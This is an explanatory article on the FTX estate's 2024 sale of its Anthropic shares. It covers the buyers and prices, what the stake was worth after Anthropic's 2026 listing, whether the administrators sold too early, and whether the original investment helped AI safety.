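In February 2024 the administrators asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for permission to sell the stake, either by auction or privately. They gave its exact size but blacked out the price they hoped for, arguing that publishing it could discourage higher offers. The Block reported that they also asked for a shorter notice period so the court could decide at its next hearing.

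Judge John Dorsey approved the sale on February 22. David Adler, a lawyer who said he represented some of the creditors, had objected that the sale might weaken their rights, and the parties resolved the objection by adding wording to the order. Andrew Dietderich, a lawyer for FTX, told the court that the administrators were selling the shares "as we are selling everything and putting the money in the bank", according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*.

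According to BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale*, some creditors argued that the shares should benefit FTX's customers in particular. If the shares belonged to the customers whose deposits had paid for them, other creditors, such as Alameda's lenders, would have had no claim on the proceeds. The sale could go ahead without resolving this dispute, because a court can divide cash as easily as shares.

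The administrators sold the shares in two batches. The first went to 24 buyers, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. The second appeared in a court filing on May 31. The table combines coverage of the filings from The Block, Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* and Bitcoinist.

| Buyer | Shares | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| **First sale** | **29.5M** | **$884M** |
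| ATIC Third International Investment, linked to Abu Dhabi's state investor Mubadala | 16.6M | $500M |
| Jane Street | 3.3M | $100M |
| Funds managed by Fidelity | 1.5M | $44M |
| Others | 8.1M | $240M |
| **Second sale** | **15M** | **$452M** |
| G Squared, a venture capital fund | 4.5M | $135M |
| Others | 10.5M | $317M |
| **Total** | **44.5M** | **$1,336M** |

Buyers in both sales paid about $30 a share, which valued Anthropic at about $17 billion. The company had recently discussed raising money at a valuation of $18.4 billion, and another report put its latest valuation at $15 billion, according to Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024). The administrators therefore seem to have got roughly the market price, even though they were selling a large block that few people could buy. They sold the shares for about $836 million more than Alameda had paid.

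The filings also show a mistake in Fortune's coverage of the listing. Grigera Naón writes that Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, spent $1.34 billion on the shares. That is the total for all the buyers, including two others named in the same article, the Ford Foundation and the fund linked to Mubadala. Jane Street paid $100 million in the first sale. Even if it had also bought everything in the second sale that G Squared did not, it would have spent about $417 million, less than a third of the total.

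The $35 billion windfall in the headline is roughly what the entire former FTX stake would have been worth at the top of the price range Anthropic had proposed for its listing. The shares Jane Street bought in the first sale would have been worth about $3.2 billion at the end of the first day's trading.

### What the shares were worth after the listing

Anthropic priced its offering at $83 a share on November 18, 2026, above the proposed range of $70 to $78, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 980 million shares, about 24 million of them from existing shareholders. The underwriters bought an extra 147 million, bringing the total to about $93.5 billion, based on figures Anthropic (2026) gave when the offering closed. Google, Broadcom and other suppliers also bought shares. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the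 offering and a private sale held alongside it, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. Multiplying that by the 44.5 million shares that the administrators sold gives only $4.3 billion, a tenth of the widely reported figure. The difference is a stock split. On September 17, Anthropic had replaced each of its Class A and Class N common shares with ten, as the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026) reported. Class A shares have votes and Class N shares do not. Alameda had bought preferred shares, but these normally convert into common shares when a company lists, at a rate adjusted for any split. The calculation is therefore

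44,539,240 × 10 = 445,392,400 shares

445,392,400 × $97.17 = $43.28 billion

This is about 32 times the $1.34 billion the administrators received, and about 87 times what Alameda paid.

One buyer's holding provides an independent check. DAMAC, a Dubai property group chaired by Hussain Sajwani, paid $50 million for about 1.67 million of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024. *Forbes* now values Sajwani's Anthropic holding at $1.9 billion and attributes nearly three-quarters of it to the FTX purchase, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. That makes the FTX shares worth about $1.4 billion. Without the split, they would be worth about $150 million.

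The $43.3 billion valuation of the former FTX stake changes quickly with the share price. At the first trade, at $111.50 a share, the stake was worth $49.7 billion. A day later the price closed at $88.91, which put the stake at $39.6 billion. The one-day fall from $43.3 billion was about $3.7 billion, nearly three times what the administrators had received for all the shares.

Estimates of the stake's value can be far too high if they use its old percentage instead of the number of shares. A month before the listing, EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplied 7.84% by a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion, while noting that this left out later dilution. Because Anthropic had issued many more shares since early 2024, the stake would have shrunk to about 2.5%, worth roughly $37 billion at that valuation.

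### Did the administrators sell too early?

In his interview with the Times, Bankman-Fried expressed frustration over the sale of the Anthropic stake and criticised the administrators. The complaint fits his argument on appeal that his investments were sound.

With hindsight, holding the shares would have raised far more money, but the administrators were working for people who had already waited more than a year for their deposits. FTX's *Disclosure Statement for Debtors’ Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* (2024) stressed speed and the cost to creditors of waiting, and pointed out that victims of the fraudster Bernard Madoff were still receiving payments more than 15 years after his arrest.

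It is also unclear how much of a later gain customers would have received. Bankruptcy law fixed each claim at its dollar value on the day FTX filed. The cryptocurrency SOL was then worth $16, about 9% of its price in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). A customer with 100 SOL on the exchange therefore had a claim of $1,600, although the same coins were worth nearly $18,000 in April 2024. The following month, the administrators forecast that customers would recover 118% to 142% of their claims, so this customer could expect about $1,900 to $2,300.

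Once creditors had been paid what the plan allowed, further gains could have gone to others. Axios noted that venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital and Paradigm, which had invested about $2 billion in FTX, could receive any surplus. Customers would have borne the risk of a fall in Anthropic's price without being sure of sharing fully in a rise. Many would have wanted a surplus to make up for the coins they had lost, but they would probably have had to negotiate or sue for it.

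Holding the shares carried considerable risk. In early 2024 Anthropic was one of several companies spending heavily to catch up with OpenAI, its shares were hard to sell, and the administrators could not know when it would list. Suppose the shares would end up worth either $43.3 billion or nothing. An investor indifferent to risk would hold them if the chance of success were above about 3%, since 3.1% of $43.3 billion is $1.34 billion. An ordinary technology fund might sensibly take that bet, but a customer waiting for savings would not, especially if somebody else might receive most of the gains.

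How bad an early sale looks can depend heavily on when it is judged. In 2024 the administrators sold between 25 million and 30 million SOL at about $64 each, and creditors complained that the price was too low. By January 2025 SOL had reached $293.31, and the complaint seemed justified. But on November 20, 2026, the day after Anthropic's debut, SOL was at $68.50, according to Basis Desk, only about 7% above the sale price. The administrators also sold a $200,000 stake in Anysphere at cost in 2023, apparently the one the Future Fund had bought, and SpaceX later acquired the company at a reported valuation of $60 billion. The administrators followed the same policy in selling Anthropic, Anysphere and SOL, but only the Anthropic and Anysphere sales look bad now.

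The second Anthropic sale is harder to defend than the first. On May 7, 2024, more than three weeks before reporting that sale, the administrators forecast that customers would recover at least 118% of their claims. They expected to distribute at least $14.5 billion, so the $452 million from the sale was only about 3% of the total. Without it, the lowest forecast would have been roughly 114%, still more than full repayment. The 15 million shares sold would have been worth $14.6 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading.

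The administrators could have put those shares in a trust and let each creditor choose between cash and a part of the trust, so that the people whose money was at risk made the decision. This would have taken longer to negotiate, and full repayment was not guaranteed. On January 31, Dietderich had told the court that it was only an "objective within reach", Axios reported. Still, the administrators credited the bankruptcy process with giving them time to sell volatile investments gradually, and they had already paused an attempt to sell the Anthropic stake in 2023. Keeping a third of it for another year or two would have been a reasonable choice, even without foreseeing what happened.

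Bankman-Fried himself has little cause to complain about any of this. He had put customers' money into a risky start-up without asking them. If Anthropic had failed, they would have lost the whole $500 million, and they had never been offered a share of the profit if it succeeded.

### What the money did for Anthropic

The $500 million came when Anthropic had no product or revenue, and the other Series B investors together put in only $80 million. Anthropic had to pay for the large amount of computing power needed to train its models before it could sell anything. With $204 million instead of $704 million, it would probably have trained smaller models, hired fewer people, or sought a partnership with a large technology company sooner.

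Anthropic might still have succeeded without Bankman-Fried's investment. Its founders were well-known researchers from OpenAI, and Google and Amazon began investing in the company within about two years. Public interest in AI also rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which made it easier for AI companies to raise money. Bankman-Fried's investment therefore probably mattered most between the spring of 2022 and early 2023. By 2026, Anthropic had kept more than 230 times as much money from its listing and the private sale as it had received from him.

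Anthropic did not have to return the investment when FTX collapsed. It had sold shares at a price that other investors also paid, and those shares soon became one of the FTX administrators' most valuable assets. The Alignment Research Center returned most of its grant. Charities that had already spent their grants on research had no comparable asset to offer FTX's creditors.

### Did it serve AI safety?

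Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic was his largest contribution to AI safety, if it counts as one, at about 25 times what the Future Fund had committed to AI by June 2022. Many people in the field would not count it, because Anthropic also builds some of the world's most capable AI systems.

Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders. It says they can then study the most capable models directly and show competitors that precautions are practical. In 2022 the company published a method for training a model to follow written principles by having it criticise and revise its own answers. In 2023 it adopted a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later introduced similar ones. If those precautions spread partly because of Anthropic, a grant to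 an outside research group could hardly have had the same effect.

The company's legal structure is also meant to protect its purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, explains that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board.

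Critics reply that a well-funded competitor makes the others hurry. Money that pays for safety research at Anthropic also pays for more powerful models, and the company needs those models to sell well. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes the core of the business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot". He adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers more a means of good governance than of AI safety.

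A prospectus is partly a sales document, so it may understate how much a company would give up for safety. But investors can sue over misleading statements in it, which makes it more informative than an ordinary advertisement.

The first version of Claude is a useful test of the two views. Anthropic has said it had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022, a few months after the Series B, and held it back partly to avoid setting off a race. That was a sacrifice, since the first company to release a popular chatbot stood to gain a lot. But OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Holding Claude back delayed the race by a few months at most, and by then Anthropic needed products and much larger investors to keep up.

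Whether the $500 million helped depends largely on what other companies would have done without Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google would have moved just as fast, the investment added a developer that did more safety research than most, without speeding up AI development much. If competition from Anthropic made them release models sooner or test them less, the harm could outweigh the benefit of the research. Nobody has a good estimate of that effect, and Anthropic held Claude back for only a few months in 2022, which is too short a period to estimate it from.
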